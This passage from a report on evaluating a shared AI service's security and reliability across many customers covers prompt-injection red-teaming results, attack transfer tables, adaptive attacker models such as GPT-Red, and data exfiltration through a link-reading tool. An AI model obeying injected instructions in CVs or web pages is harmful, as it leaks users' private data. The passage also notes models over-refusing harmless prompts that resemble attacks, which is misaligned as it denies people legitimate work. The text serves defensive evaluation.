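Neither rate predicts how often attacks will succeed in real use. In the later competition, participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action the model had to take. The organisers also asked for filters to be turned off. A real attacker usually knows less and also has to get past the filters.

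### Later rounds and developers' own results

Gray Swan held further rounds in 2026. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from the first quarter's round, which had 28 new scenarios, to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The estimate was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 5.5% for its predecessor Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses 1,810 attacks from the first two quarters and reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

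It is safer to compare models within each company's test than across the two, and both tests show a large improvement over the previous model. The results don't establish that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra, because the two companies used different sets of attacks. That difference could affect the rates, as GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% and 27.0% illustrate. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 without additional safeguards, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with them.

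OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to write attacks. GPT-Red's indirect attacks worked 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against Astra. This is an 18-fold drop, compared with a roughly threefold drop for Gray Swan's attacks. The two measures aren't equivalent, but one would expect a larger drop for GPT-Red's attacks because OpenAI trained Astra to resist them.

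The choice of attacker can even reverse a ranking. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-Red's indirect attacks had their lowest success rate, 2.94%, against Luna, another version of GPT-5.6. But in Anthropic's test with Gray Swan's attacks, Luna did much worse than Sol, with a 43.9% chance of failing within 15 attempts. A provider that used only one of these tests could choose the wrong model for its customers.

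How often attacks succeed also depends on the type of work. Anthropic found that attacks on its Claude Mythos 5 model succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding tasks but 29.7% in a web browser. With the company's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. By the calculation for a clean run, this supports a failure rate below about 2.3% for similar scenarios and attackers.

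### From one attempt to a hundred

In the competition reported in March 2026, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.968ⁿ. That is 28% for 10 attempts and 96% for 100.

The same calculation can be checked against published results for three of Anthropic's models. They come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from VentureBeat and from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5:

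| Model and test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Predicted chance of a success | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |

The prediction is always too high, and the error is small only for 10 attempts. This happens because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose 6.4% of attempts succeed on half of a service's deployments and none succeed on the other half. The average success rate is still 3.2%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen deployment succeeds is only about 50%.

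The prediction can also be too low, because attackers learn from earlier tries. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacking model a fixed number of tries, and it succeeded more often when it could see the result of each try before making the next. A few skilled people also had a disproportionate effect on the competition's results, so an average attempt is a poor guide to what an expert can do.

Attempts on different customers also depend on each other. Suppose an attacker sends one text to ten customers with identical components, and it has a 3.2% chance of working on all of them and otherwise works on none. The chance of breaking at least one customer is then 3.2%, compared with 28% if the attempts were independent. But if the text works, all ten customers fail at the same time.

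### Building a transfer table

The evaluator can start by attacking the shared component alone. To test the document reader, the evaluator connects it to the model with a plain system prompt and no tools, then gives it hostile files. The evaluator records whether the hostile text survives the reader, gets past the filter and changes what the model does. Repeating the attacks with the filter off also helps. These tests take few resources, so the evaluator can make thousands of attempts.

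The next step is to attack the component inside several reference deployments, which are test copies of real customers' products, filled with dummy data and chosen to differ in their instructions, tools and hosting routes. The most effort should go to the best-defended deployment, because attacks that succeed there are the most likely to work elsewhere. Attacks developed only against the weakest deployment may all fail on stronger ones, making those look safer than they are.

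The evaluator should put hostile text only where an outsider could put it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan followed a similar rule when it tested the Beam model in 85 realistic tasks. At the recruiter, any applicant can supply a CV. At the clinic, an outsider would have to get text into a leaflet. If that seems impossible, the evaluator should record "no route" instead of "safe", because the clinic might start accepting uploaded files next month.

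Finally, the evaluator replays each successful attack on the other deployments. Because attacks don't work reliably, one replay isn't enough. If an attack works half the time, a single replay misses it in 50% of cases, while ten miss it in about 0.1%. Suppose the evaluator finds five attacks in test copies of four products that use the document reader, including those of an insurer and a letting agent, and replays each attack ten times on each:

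| Attack | Found at | Bank | Insurer | Letting agent | Recruiter | Deployments broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bank | 6 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 3 of 4 |
| B | Recruiter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 of 4 |
| C | Recruiter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 of 4 |
| D | Insurer | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| E | Letting agent | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 of 4 |

On average, an attack breaks 35% of the deployments, but attack A breaks 75%. The evaluator should report both figures, because a sensible attacker would use attack A and ignore the other four. The 75% is very uncertain because it comes from only four deployments. It is also likely to be too high, because the evaluator picked attack A for having broken the most deployments. It is therefore worth replaying the attack on new deployments before estimating how many customers it could affect.

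The evaluator should also check the zeros. Attack A may fail at the letting agent because the model resists it, or only because it needs a tool that the letting agent doesn't have. In the second case, the evaluator should change the goal to something the assistant can do and try again. Pasting a recorded conversation from one product into another can also distort the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that replaying recorded work on a different model can cause unexpected behaviour, so it is better to run each deployment from the beginning.

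For each break, the evaluator also needs to record how much harm the attacker could do, because the table counts every broken deployment equally.

### Attackers that adapt

Replaying an old attack text shows whether it still works, but real attackers change their texts. CAISI, the US government centre that helped to analyse the 2026 results, says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that evaluations have to keep adapting because attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to particular defences. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) found that four models gave more dangerous answers to harmful questions when the system prompt was automatically refined than when it was fixed.

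GPT-Red shows how an adaptive test can work. The evaluator gives it a goal, such as getting an agent to send out private data, and a place where it may insert text. GPT-Red writes an attack, runs it on the target and revises it based on the result until it accepts the attack or runs out of time. During training, OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for attacks that worked and rewarded the target models for resisting them while still completing their tasks. Automatic checks rejected attacks that changed anything a realistic outsider couldn't change.

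OpenAI ran GPT-Red on its own copy of the competition reported in March 2026. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans, who could attack GPT-5.1 only in the second main round and divided their time among 13 models. But the gap is so large that an evaluator shouldn't treat the humans' results as the most an attacker could achieve.

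Skill at attacking can also transfer to a new target when a particular attack text doesn't. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes models that were trained to attack other models using only tasks from GitHub, a site for sharing code. They also succeeded on shopping and everyday tasks, against models they hadn't trained against, and on a separate benchmark with banking and travel tasks. Someone who has practised on the school's tutor may therefore be better at attacking the bank, even if every text they wrote for the school fails there.

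An evaluator of the invented service could give an adaptive attacker, human or automated, the failed replays in the transfer table and a fixed number of attempts to make them work. The results should go in a separate column, because a deployment that resists attack A but fails against a revised version after 20 attempts is not secure. Using at least two attackers with different methods helps, because GPT-5.6 Luna performed so differently against GPT-Red and Gray Swan's participants.

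### Retesting after a fix

If the provider retrains its filter to block an attack, replaying that attack shows only that the filter now recognises that text. The evaluator should also try reworded versions, start a new adaptive attack against the repaired service, and send ordinary CVs and payslips to check that the filter doesn't block them.

OpenAI did some of this for Astra. It retested the model on attacks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds with its latest attacking models. In its fixed tests of harmful requests, half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Without those prompts, a good result might only mean that the model had learned to recognise one attacker's style. The evaluator could similarly withhold some successful attacks from the provider until after the repair, unless they are dangerous enough to need fixing immediately.

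A fix to a shared component can also affect deployments that were never vulnerable, so the evaluator should use the component table to decide which ones to retest.

### Deciding when to stop

In the competition reported in March 2026, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, even for the strongest models. An evaluator who keeps testing until attacks stop working may therefore never finish. Evaluators should decide in advance how many attempts and hours each attacker gets, and report those numbers with the result.

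Stopping after a run of failed attacks can be badly misleading. Suppose the evaluator allows up to 3,000 attempts and passes the component as soon as 300 in a row have failed. If 1% of attempts succeed, and they are independent, a single set of 300 has only about a 5% chance of containing no successes. But the chance of 300 consecutive failures somewhere in 3,000 attempts is about 80%, so the evaluator would usually pass the component, in most cases after seeing some attacks succeed.

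The evaluator can reasonably stop early after finding an attack so serious that the provider must repair the service anyway. The number of attempts before that attack gives only a poor estimate of the success rate, and the evaluator should start again with the full budget after the repair. The pass criteria should specify how much transfer to tolerate.

The evaluator also needs to limit who sees the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and published only 95 attacks, none of which worked on a closed model. The provider should be similarly careful with attack A. If it sends the text to all 200 customers before fixing the filter, a leak by any of them would give outsiders a working attack on the other customers. It could instead tell customers which component is at risk and what to switch off until the filter is fixed.

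## Guarantees for customers the provider has not seen

A new customer can open an account the day after an evaluation ends and use the service for a purpose nobody has tested. The provider can still make this customer a conditional promise, which holds as long as the customer meets written conditions. If the service produces forecasts, the provider may also be able to make a promise that holds for a class of customers, whatever each of them uses the forecasts for.

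### Safety under stated conditions

In the car industry, the supplier of a "safety element out of context" doesn't know which cars the part will go into. It has to assume what the hazards will be, so its promise is conditional on those assumptions. Part 10 of ISO 26262, which contains guidelines, describes the approach and gives examples for a whole system, a hardware component and a software component (ISO, 2018).

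ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical industry's association, explains how this works for software. The supplier assumes which safety requirements the part must meet, for example that a steering lock must never engage while the car is moving. It also writes down its assumptions of use, such as how quickly another part will report the car's speed. It then builds and tests the part, sets out the evidence that it meets the assumed requirements, and gives the buyer a safety manual with the requirements, the assumptions and installation instructions.

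The integrator, the company that puts the part into a car, must check that the assumed requirements match what this car needs and that the car meets every assumption of use. If something doesn't match, the integrator must add its own safety measures or choose another part. It must also handle any safety requirements the part doesn't cover and justify any departure from the manual. ZVEI warns that companies can easily overlook this work when they decide to use a ready-made part.

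Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) describes the safety manual as a contract that binds both supplier and carmaker. If the carmaker breaks an assumption, the supplier's safety argument no longer holds, even if the part works perfectly. Intertek also claims, without giving figures, that most integration problems come from broken assumptions rather than technical failures. The company sells help with writing safety manuals.

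One very short assumption in Microchip's *System-level Hardware Safety Requirements* is that all power supplies "should have proper bypass caps", which are small capacitors that steady the voltage. The integrator has to check the finished product against this assumption. An engineer can look for the capacitors on the circuit board, but still has to know what counts as "proper".

### Three assumptions for the invented service

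The provider of the invented service could put these assumptions in its manual:

| Assumption of use | What the provider promises if it holds | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval: no tool sends, pays, changes or deletes anything until an employee has approved that particular action | Hostile text in a document can't cause a payment or send out data by itself | Call every tool from a test account without approval and confirm that nothing happens |
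| Filtering: all text that outsiders can write goes through the provider's filter before it reaches the model | The filter catches hostile instructions at the rate the provider measured | Put a marked sentence in every source that outsiders can write to, and look for it in the filter's log |
| Full answer: the end user receives everything the model writes | Any warning in the answer reaches the end user | Request an answer of 2,000 characters and compare it with what arrives |

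The clinic's 300-character limit on text messages breaks the full-answer assumption. The clinic could remove the limit, or put warnings at the start of each message and test that this works.

The recruiter meets all three assumptions until it adds a tool that opens the links in a CV, so that the model can look at an applicant's portfolio. The tool only reads web pages, so the recruiter sees no need for anyone to approve its use. But the tool passes the text of each page straight to the model, which breaks the filtering assumption. An applicant can now put a hostile instruction on a website and avoid the filter that would have caught it in the CV.

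The tool also breaks the approval assumption. This is easier to miss because the tool seems only to read pages, but it can also send data. To open a page, it has to send the page's address to the website. A hijacked model could invent an address that contains another applicant's details, and the website's owner would receive them.

The marked-sentence check would reveal the filtering problem quickly. The recruiter could then send the text of each page through the filter and let the tool open only the exact links printed in the CV, or it could remove the tool. If the recruiter does nothing, the provider's own tests will still pass, because neither the model nor the filter has changed.

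On the direct route, the provider can notice some new tools itself, because the model needs a description of each tool it can call. But if the recruiter's own software fetches the page and pastes the text into the prompt, the provider sees no tool. The recruiter therefore has to repeat the checks whenever it changes how text reaches the model.

Assumptions also need precise wording. Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues (2012), in *Safety Element out of Context*, warned that requirements based on assumptions are inherently ambiguous, which makes it difficult to decide who in the supply chain is responsible for what. If the approval assumption were worded only as "human approval", one bank might have an employee read each payment while another might have someone click "approve all" every morning. An assumption that the customer "maintains appropriate oversight" would be even worse, because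 nobody could test it and so it would mainly be used to shift blame after an accident.

### When nobody can fully specify the part

A short list can cover what a steering lock must and must not do, but nobody can write such a list for a language model. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) found that the standard did not address the special characteristics of machine learning, which can create hazards even when no component malfunctions. It recommended setting different safety requirements for functions that engineers can't fully specify, and allowing machine learning only in individual components, not as a single system that does everything from input to output.

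ISO has since published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles (ISO, 2024). According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), it covers AI models and the AI system as a whole, while ordinary software inside that system, such as code that prepares the data, stays under ISO 26262. These rules don't apply to the invented service, but its provider could similarly write conventional requirements for the code that enforces approvals and a different kind of promise for the model.

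Another car standard, ISO 21448, is a useful precedent because it covers components that perform badly without being broken. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies it to software that plans a car's path. The component's supplier can assume how often it may perform inadequately and document the conditions known to trigger this. The carmaker then checks whether those assumptions hold for the whole vehicle.

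The provider could promise, for instance, that the service misreads no more than 1 typed payslip in 1,000, and list handwriting and margin notes as known causes of errors. The bank could then decide whether it can tolerate that rate, and have an employee read any handwritten payslips.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) also argue for promises that hold with a stated probability. They reason that a language model agent can fail in an unlimited number of ways, so developers can't list them all in advance.

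The guaranteed probability of safety has to include how often the customer meets the assumption. If the service is safe in 99% of requests that meet the approval assumption, and the bank's staff follow the approval procedure in 95% of requests, the provider can guarantee safety for only 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, of all requests. Many of the others may also be safe, but the provider hasn't guaranteed it.

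A provider can calculate a minimum for how often several safeguards all work, even without knowing whether they tend to fail on the same requests. If three safeguards each work in 99% of requests, all three work in at least 100% − 3 × 1% = 97%. But if each works in only 60%, the calculation gives 100% − 3 × 40% = −20%, which is no guarantee.

Bensalem and colleagues point out that some conditions can't be checked until shortly before the system acts. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms. Software can compare the plan with the care home's policies in advance, but detecting that one room is closed for a clinical procedure requires current information about the building. Similarly, the bank can check at installation that its approval step works, but the step also has to run for every payment. Their position paper only sketches a design, and it lists unsolved problems,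 including how to estimate the probabilities from records that aren't independent and what to do when use drifts away from the tested conditions.

The manual also needs the assumption that the customer's requests resemble the test requests, which is probably the hardest assumption to check. The bank could run a few hundred of its own payslips through the service before relying on the provider's failure rate.

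A general-purpose model also has abilities the customer doesn't want. ZVEI discusses this problem for car software, which often contains functions that a particular car doesn't need. ISO 26262 allows these functions to remain if the integrator can make sure they are inactive, for example by monitoring which functions run. The recruiter wants a model that scores CVs, but the same model can give medical advice, and the recruiter can't turn that ability off because it isn't a separate function. A filter can block most medical questions, but that is a weaker guarantee than showing that a function never runs.

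Assumptions of use therefore carry over well to tools, filters and the delivery of answers, which people can inspect. For the content of the answers, they support only a measured failure rate under limited conditions.

### One fraud forecast for a bank and a shop

Some forecasts can be useful to customers with very different costs, even if the provider doesn't know those costs. Suppose the invented service also estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent. The bank blocks payments with a risk of 10% or more, and an online shop blocks those with a risk of 50% or more.

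Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*, give the formula that connects costs to thresholds. If a missed fraud costs 1, a wrongly blocked payment costs γ and the probability of fraud is p, allowing the payment costs p on average and blocking it costs γ(1 − p). Blocking is cheaper when

p > γ / (1 + γ)

For the bank, a missed fraud costs nine times as much as a wrong block, so γ is 1/9 and the threshold is 10%. For the shop, the two mistakes cost the same, so γ is 1 and the threshold is 50%.

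These thresholds work if the forecast is calibrated, which means that 20% of the payments with a forecast of 20% turn out to be fraudulent, and likewise for every other forecast. Suppose the bank and the shop each receive 10,000 payments with these calibrated forecasts:

| Forecast | Payments | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8,000 | 160 | 7,840 |
| 20% | 1,500 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 70% | 500 | 350 | 150 |

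If a wrong block costs each of them £1, a missed fraud costs the bank £9 and the shop £1. Their total costs under different rules would be:

| Rule | Bank | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | £7,290 | £810 |
| Block at 50% or more | £4,290 | **£610** |
| Block at 10% or more | **£2,790** | £1,510 |
| Block everything | £9,190 | £9,190 |

Each customer does best with its own threshold, and neither has to tell the provider its costs. If fraud becomes more expensive for the shop, the shop can lower its threshold without asking for a new forecast.

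The forecast has to be calibrated on each customer's own payments, though. Suppose that 5% of the payments with a 20% forecast are fraudulent at the bank and 35% at the shop. The forecast is right on average across the two, but the bank would block 1,425 honest payments in that group to stop 75 frauds, which costs more than twice as much as letting all 1,500 through. In a related problem, the hospitals with the sepsis model needed different thresholds to catch the same share of cases.

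### Regret and swap regret

Regret measures how much better a customer could have done in hindsight by following a simple alternative. Ordinary regret compares the customer's results with those of always taking the same action, such as a shop blocking every payment. Swap regret also considers replacing one action with another every time the customer took it. For example, the shop might have done better by allowing every payment it blocked and keeping its other decisions, or by reversing all its decisions.

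*Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) gives an example of how the same forecasts can suit one customer and fail another. In a fraud version of that example, 500 fraudulent payments each have a forecast of 45%, and 500 honest payments each have a forecast of 55%. The bank blocks all 1,000 because every forecast is above its 10% threshold. The average forecast is 50% and half the payments are fraudulent, so the bank would not do better by allowing them all.

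The shop, whose threshold is 50%, allows every fraudulent payment and blocks every honest one, making 1,000 mistakes. Blocking every payment would have led to 500 mistakes, so its ordinary regret is 0.5 mistakes per payment. Reversing every decision would have led to none, so its swap regret is 1 mistake per payment. This can happen even when the thresholds are close together. In Roth and Shi's version, where the two kinds of mistake are nearly equally bad, a customer that blocked at 45% would do as well as possible.

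The forecast failed the shop because it was wrong on average for the payments the shop blocked and for those it allowed. A forecast without this fault is decision calibrated. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, measure the fault by adding up the differences between outcomes and forecasts for each action separately and dividing by the total number of cases. If the largest result, ignoring its sign, is ε, then

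swap regret ≤ 2 × L × (number of actions) × ε

L is the most a customer's payoff can change per unit of change in the outcome. The shop has two actions, and a correct decision is worth 1 and a mistake 0, so L is 1. If ε is 0.01, the bound is 2 × 1 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.04, so no consistent change to the shop's decisions could prevent more than 4 mistakes per 100 payments. With the 45% and 55% forecasts, ε is 0.275 and the bound is 1.1, just above the shop's actual swap regret of 1.

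An evaluator who knows a customer's threshold can calculate ε from past payments. The provider needs a forecast that works for thresholds it doesn't know, and Roth and Shi show how to produce one when the forecast is a single number. The bank allows payments with forecasts below 10% and blocks the rest, so each of its actions covers one unbroken range of forecasts. The same is true of any customer whose payoff from each action is linear in the outcome. A forecast that is right on average over every range is therefore right on average for every action of every such customer.

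The number of ranges is manageable. With 10,000 forecasts, the method rounds each to about the nearest percentage point, which leaves at most about 10,000 ranges to keep accurate. After T forecasts, swap regret per forecast is at most a constant multiplied by

L × (number of actions) × √(ln T / T)

Increasing the number of forecasts from 10,000 to a million reduces this bound to about an eighth of its previous value. Because the result doesn't specify the constant, an evaluator can't use the formula alone to decide whether a particular service is good enough.

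The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes, as long as the adversary can't predict the random element in the next forecast. Roth and Shi's method also reduces regret faster than the full calibration methods they compare it with. Ignoring constants and logarithms, total regret over a million forecasts would be about 1,000 with their method and 10,000 with the best of those calibration methods.

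The guarantee weakens when a forecast contains several quantities, such as the probabilities of several kinds of fraud. For two quantities, regret falls more slowly. For more than two, Roth and Shi need to know the largest number of actions a customer can have, and their main result assumes that a customer's behaviour changes gradually with the forecast. Computing time also grows exponentially with the number of quantities.

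### Calibrated but uninformative forecasts

A forecast can give customers low swap regret without being informative. Tang and colleagues note that a forecast can be perfectly calibrated even if it gives the same average for every case. In the invented service, 810 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, so the provider could give every payment a forecast of 8.1%. Both customers would then allow every payment. The bank's costs would rise from £2,790 to £7,290 and the shop's from £610 to £810, but neither would have any swap regret, because blocking every payment would cost even more.

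A provider might even prefer this forecast. If the provider earned a fee for each completed payment, the uninformative forecast would bring in fees for 10,000 payments at each customer, compared with 8,000 at the bank and 9,500 at the shop. Tang and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal forecast for the sender's goals among forecasts that are close to decision calibrated. Their examples are mostly benign, such as a government agency that wants farmers to grow a wider variety of crops, but an evaluator should still ask what the provider gains from its customers' decisions.

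Omniprediction addresses part of this problem. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that lets every customer in a class do about as well as the best rule in a chosen set, even though the customers have different goals. The rules can use facts about each case, as in "block payments over £1,000 to a new recipient". If the set includes this rule, and following it would save the bank a lot of money compared with acting on the 8.1% forecast, the forecast fails the test. The result depends on which rules the evaluator includes.

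*Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025) combines this idea with swap regret. Under this measure, the bank looks separately at the payments it blocked and the payments it allowed, and checks whether any rule in the set would have done better on either group. The paper also extends the guarantees to customers for whom the harm isn't proportional to the amount lost. A small shop might find one loss of £50,000 much worse than 50 losses of £1,000, because the large one could bankrupt it. The general bounds become exponentially weaker as the number of forecast quantities grows, but the paper gives better ones for some types of payoff common in economics.

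Frongillo and colleagues' 2026 result concerns ordinary regret, which compares a customer's losses with those from the best single forecast for all cases. A customer with low ordinary regret could still have high swap regret. They designed one algorithm that has nearly the best possible worst-case regret for every customer with bounded losses, and much lower regret for customers whose losses change smoothly with the forecast. A customer that sets aside more money as the risk rises might have smooth losses, while one that switches suddenly from allowing to blocking does not. Total regret grows roughly like √T in the worst case and ln T in the smooth case, which for a million forecasts is 1,000 and about 14, again ignoring constants.

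### What the fraud guarantee doesn't cover

All these results require measurable outcomes, and Roth and Shi's method needs each outcome before the next forecast. The bank may hear about a missed fraud only weeks later, when a customer complains. If it blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was legitimate. It could investigate a random sample of blocked payments or let a few small ones through, but both cost money. The recruiter has a harder problem, because it can't find out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. The clinic's written answers aren't forecasts, so the provider has to rely on assumptions of use and direct tests for them.

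The customer also has to act on the forecast as if it were correct. If the bank's staff override it whenever a payment looks suspicious to them, the guarantee no longer applies to what the bank does. The provider could include this requirement in the safety manual as another assumption of use.

Even when the guarantee holds, it protects only the customer's own objective. The bank does best by blocking 1,350 honest payments, because it counts each as a loss of £1. The harm to someone whose rent doesn't arrive may be much greater, but it affects the bank's threshold only if the bank chooses to count it. The guarantee also doesn't limit joint failure, since five banks could all block the same honest person's payments and each have no regret.

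## Setting the pass criteria

If one attack works against three of four customers, someone still has to decide whether that is too much failure for the provider to release the service. The evaluator should write down the pass criteria before testing starts, because a provider that picks them afterwards can almost always find some that its service meets.

Under Samwald and colleagues' text, companies that sign the EU Code must justify measurable criteria for systemic risks in a document that they confirm at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Both the overall risk and each identified risk must be acceptable, so a good average can't make up for one unacceptable risk. Each company chooses the numbers for its own criteria.

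For the invented service, seven rules are worth considering. A provider could meet any of them without making the service safer:

| Rule | What it protects | What it misses | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the pooled failure rate | End users as a whole, by limiting total failures | Small customers with high failure rates | Add easy traffic |
| Limit for every tested deployment | End users of the tested products | Untested products | Retest until lucky, or use a safer configuration during the test |
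| Limit on the estimated share of failing deployments | Customers in general, including untested ones | How many people a failing product reaches, and how badly it harms them | Open many trivial accounts |
| Limit for the worst type of use | Small groups of similar customers | Differences within a type | Merge a bad type with a good one |
| Limit on joint failure | People who depend on several customers | People harmed by one customer | Test customers that have few errors in common |
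| Limit on transfer of attacks | Customers with the same components | An attack that works only on the bank | Use weak attackers, or block only the known attack texts |
| No tolerated breach of isolation | Customers' confidential data | Leaks too rare for the tests to find | Count inconclusive tests as passes |

### Why a good average isn't enough

A customer with 0.5% of the traffic and a 20% failure rate adds only 0.5% × 20% = 0.1 percentage points to the pooled failure rate. If the service handles a million requests a day, that customer's end users see 1,000 failures a day. The service could still meet a 1% limit on the pooled rate if the other customers' failure rate averaged 0.9%.

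The provider can also improve the pooled failure rate without fixing anything. Suppose 1,200 of 100,000 requests fail, which is 1.2%. If a new customer then sends 50,000 requests to sort parcel labels and none fail, the rate drops to 0.8%.

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has tried both a worst-case rule and a pooled one. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) graded models on each of seven hazards and used the lowest result as the overall grade, to reduce the risk of overstating a model's safety. Its successor, *AILuminate* (2025), bases the overall grade on all responses combined and also grades each hazard separately. A buyer who reads only the overall grade could miss a serious weakness on one hazard.

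The two benchmarks also show how hard it is to choose a limit. *AILuminate* gives its top grade only if at most 0.1% of a model's responses are unsafe. The other grades compare the model with a reference system. A model with at most half as many unsafe responses as the reference is "Very Good", and one with at least three times as many is "Poor". The reference score is the second-best score among small, relatively open models, so at least two of those models always earn "Good" or better, however unsafe they all are. Relative grades help a buyer compare products, but the clinic needs an absolute limit because relative grades don't measure whether its patients will be safe.

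### Rules that reward the wrong thing

A limit on joint failure should apply to the joint failure rate. If it applied to the ratio of actual to expected joint failures, the provider could meet it by making the service less accurate. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants, and all five reject the same 2%. The ratio is 2,000. If each employer's error rate rises to 40% and the joint rate to 4%, the ratio falls to about 4, even though twice as many suitable applicants are rejected by all five.

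Attack tests can reward a service for refusing too much. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that a developer may train a model to recognise the style of known attacks and reject any prompt that resembles them, including harmless ones. Three of the eight models they tested gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it, possibly because of this kind of refusal or because of errors by the automated judge. Maple and colleagues recommend considering safety scores alongside capability scores, because a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe". The invented service's criteria should therefore include a limit on how many harmless requests it refuses.

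The provider can publish its limits without publishing the test cases. MLCommons keeps the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark secret so that developers can't train models to resist only those. It also keeps secret how *AILuminate* combines its automated judges' verdicts.

The isolation rule has no percentage threshold because a single confirmed leak proves that a component has a defect, which may expose other customers until the provider repairs it. After a confirmed leak, the provider should switch off the component, fix it and repeat all the isolation tests. The rule also needs a precise definition of a breach, which should exclude cache hits on the provider's own standard instructions.

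### Testing for the worst group

Machine learning researchers have studied how to train a model to improve its accuracy on its worst group instead of its average accuracy. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) defines worst-case group accuracy as a model's lowest accuracy on any group in a chosen set. In the invented service, the groups could be types of customer.

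*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) showed that a model can be very accurate on average but consistently fail on unusual groups. Training it to reduce the worst group's errors didn't help by itself, because a large model could fit every group's training data perfectly and still fail on new cases. Combining this training with stronger measures against overfitting, such as stopping early, raised the worst group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points while average accuracy stayed high. A provider that misses a worst-group limit may therefore be able to fix the problem without making the service much worse for everyone else.

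A related theory treats each group as a separate source of data and looks for one rule that does nearly as well as possible on the worst source. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, proved that this takes essentially no more examples than learning from a single source. The result is encouraging for a provider, though it doesn't reduce an evaluator's work to the same extent. A learner can use examples from the bank to improve its rule for the clinic, but an evaluator still needs tests at the clinic to show that the failure rate there is below 1%.

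Finding the worst deployment takes less work than approving every deployment. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) studies learners that choose, after each example, which source to draw from next. *On Finding the Largest Mean Among Many* (2013) shows that for some problems, a sampling plan fixed in advance needs far more samples than one that adapts to the results.

Suppose one of the 200 deployments fails 10% of the time and the others fail 0.1% of the time. With 50 tests at each, the bad deployment has a 99.5% chance of failing at least once, and about ten of the good ones will too, by chance. The evaluator can then run 300 more tests at each of those 11, for a total of 13,300 tests, compared with 70,000 if every deployment got 350. But 50 tests without a failure aren't enough to pass a deployment, because they are evidence only that its failure rate is below about 6%.

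The choice of groups determines which failures a worst-group rule can detect. Suppose each customer sends equal traffic, and five clinics fail 6% of the time while 45 gyms fail 0.2% of the time. A provider that puts them all under "health" can report a failure rate of 0.78%. The criteria should therefore list the groups before testing. Grouping end users instead of customers can also help. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) used 24 groups based on how people phrased the same question, including their language and apparent knowledge of the subject. The average score was higher than the worst group's score in every setting tested, and signs of how much the person knew had the strongest and most consistent effects.

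Small groups can also look bad by chance. If 20 types of customer all have a true failure rate of 1%, and the evaluator runs 100 tests on each, there is a 31% chance that at least one type will fail four or more tests. Uncertainty about a group's correct answers causes a similar problem. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that a learner may overfit to the errors in such a group's data, and that training for implausible worst cases makes models too pessimistic. If doctors often disagree about the right answers to the clinic's questions, the evaluator should settle which answers to accept before failing the clinic.

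Even an accurate average for a customer type gives little information about the next customer of that type. To predict that customer's result, the evaluator needs a prediction interval, which is wider than the confidence interval for the average.

### One verdict or 200

If 299 independent tests of one deployment produce no failures, they support the claim that its failure rate is below 1%. With 200 deployments, whether the evaluator needs more tests of each one depends on what the provider wants to claim.

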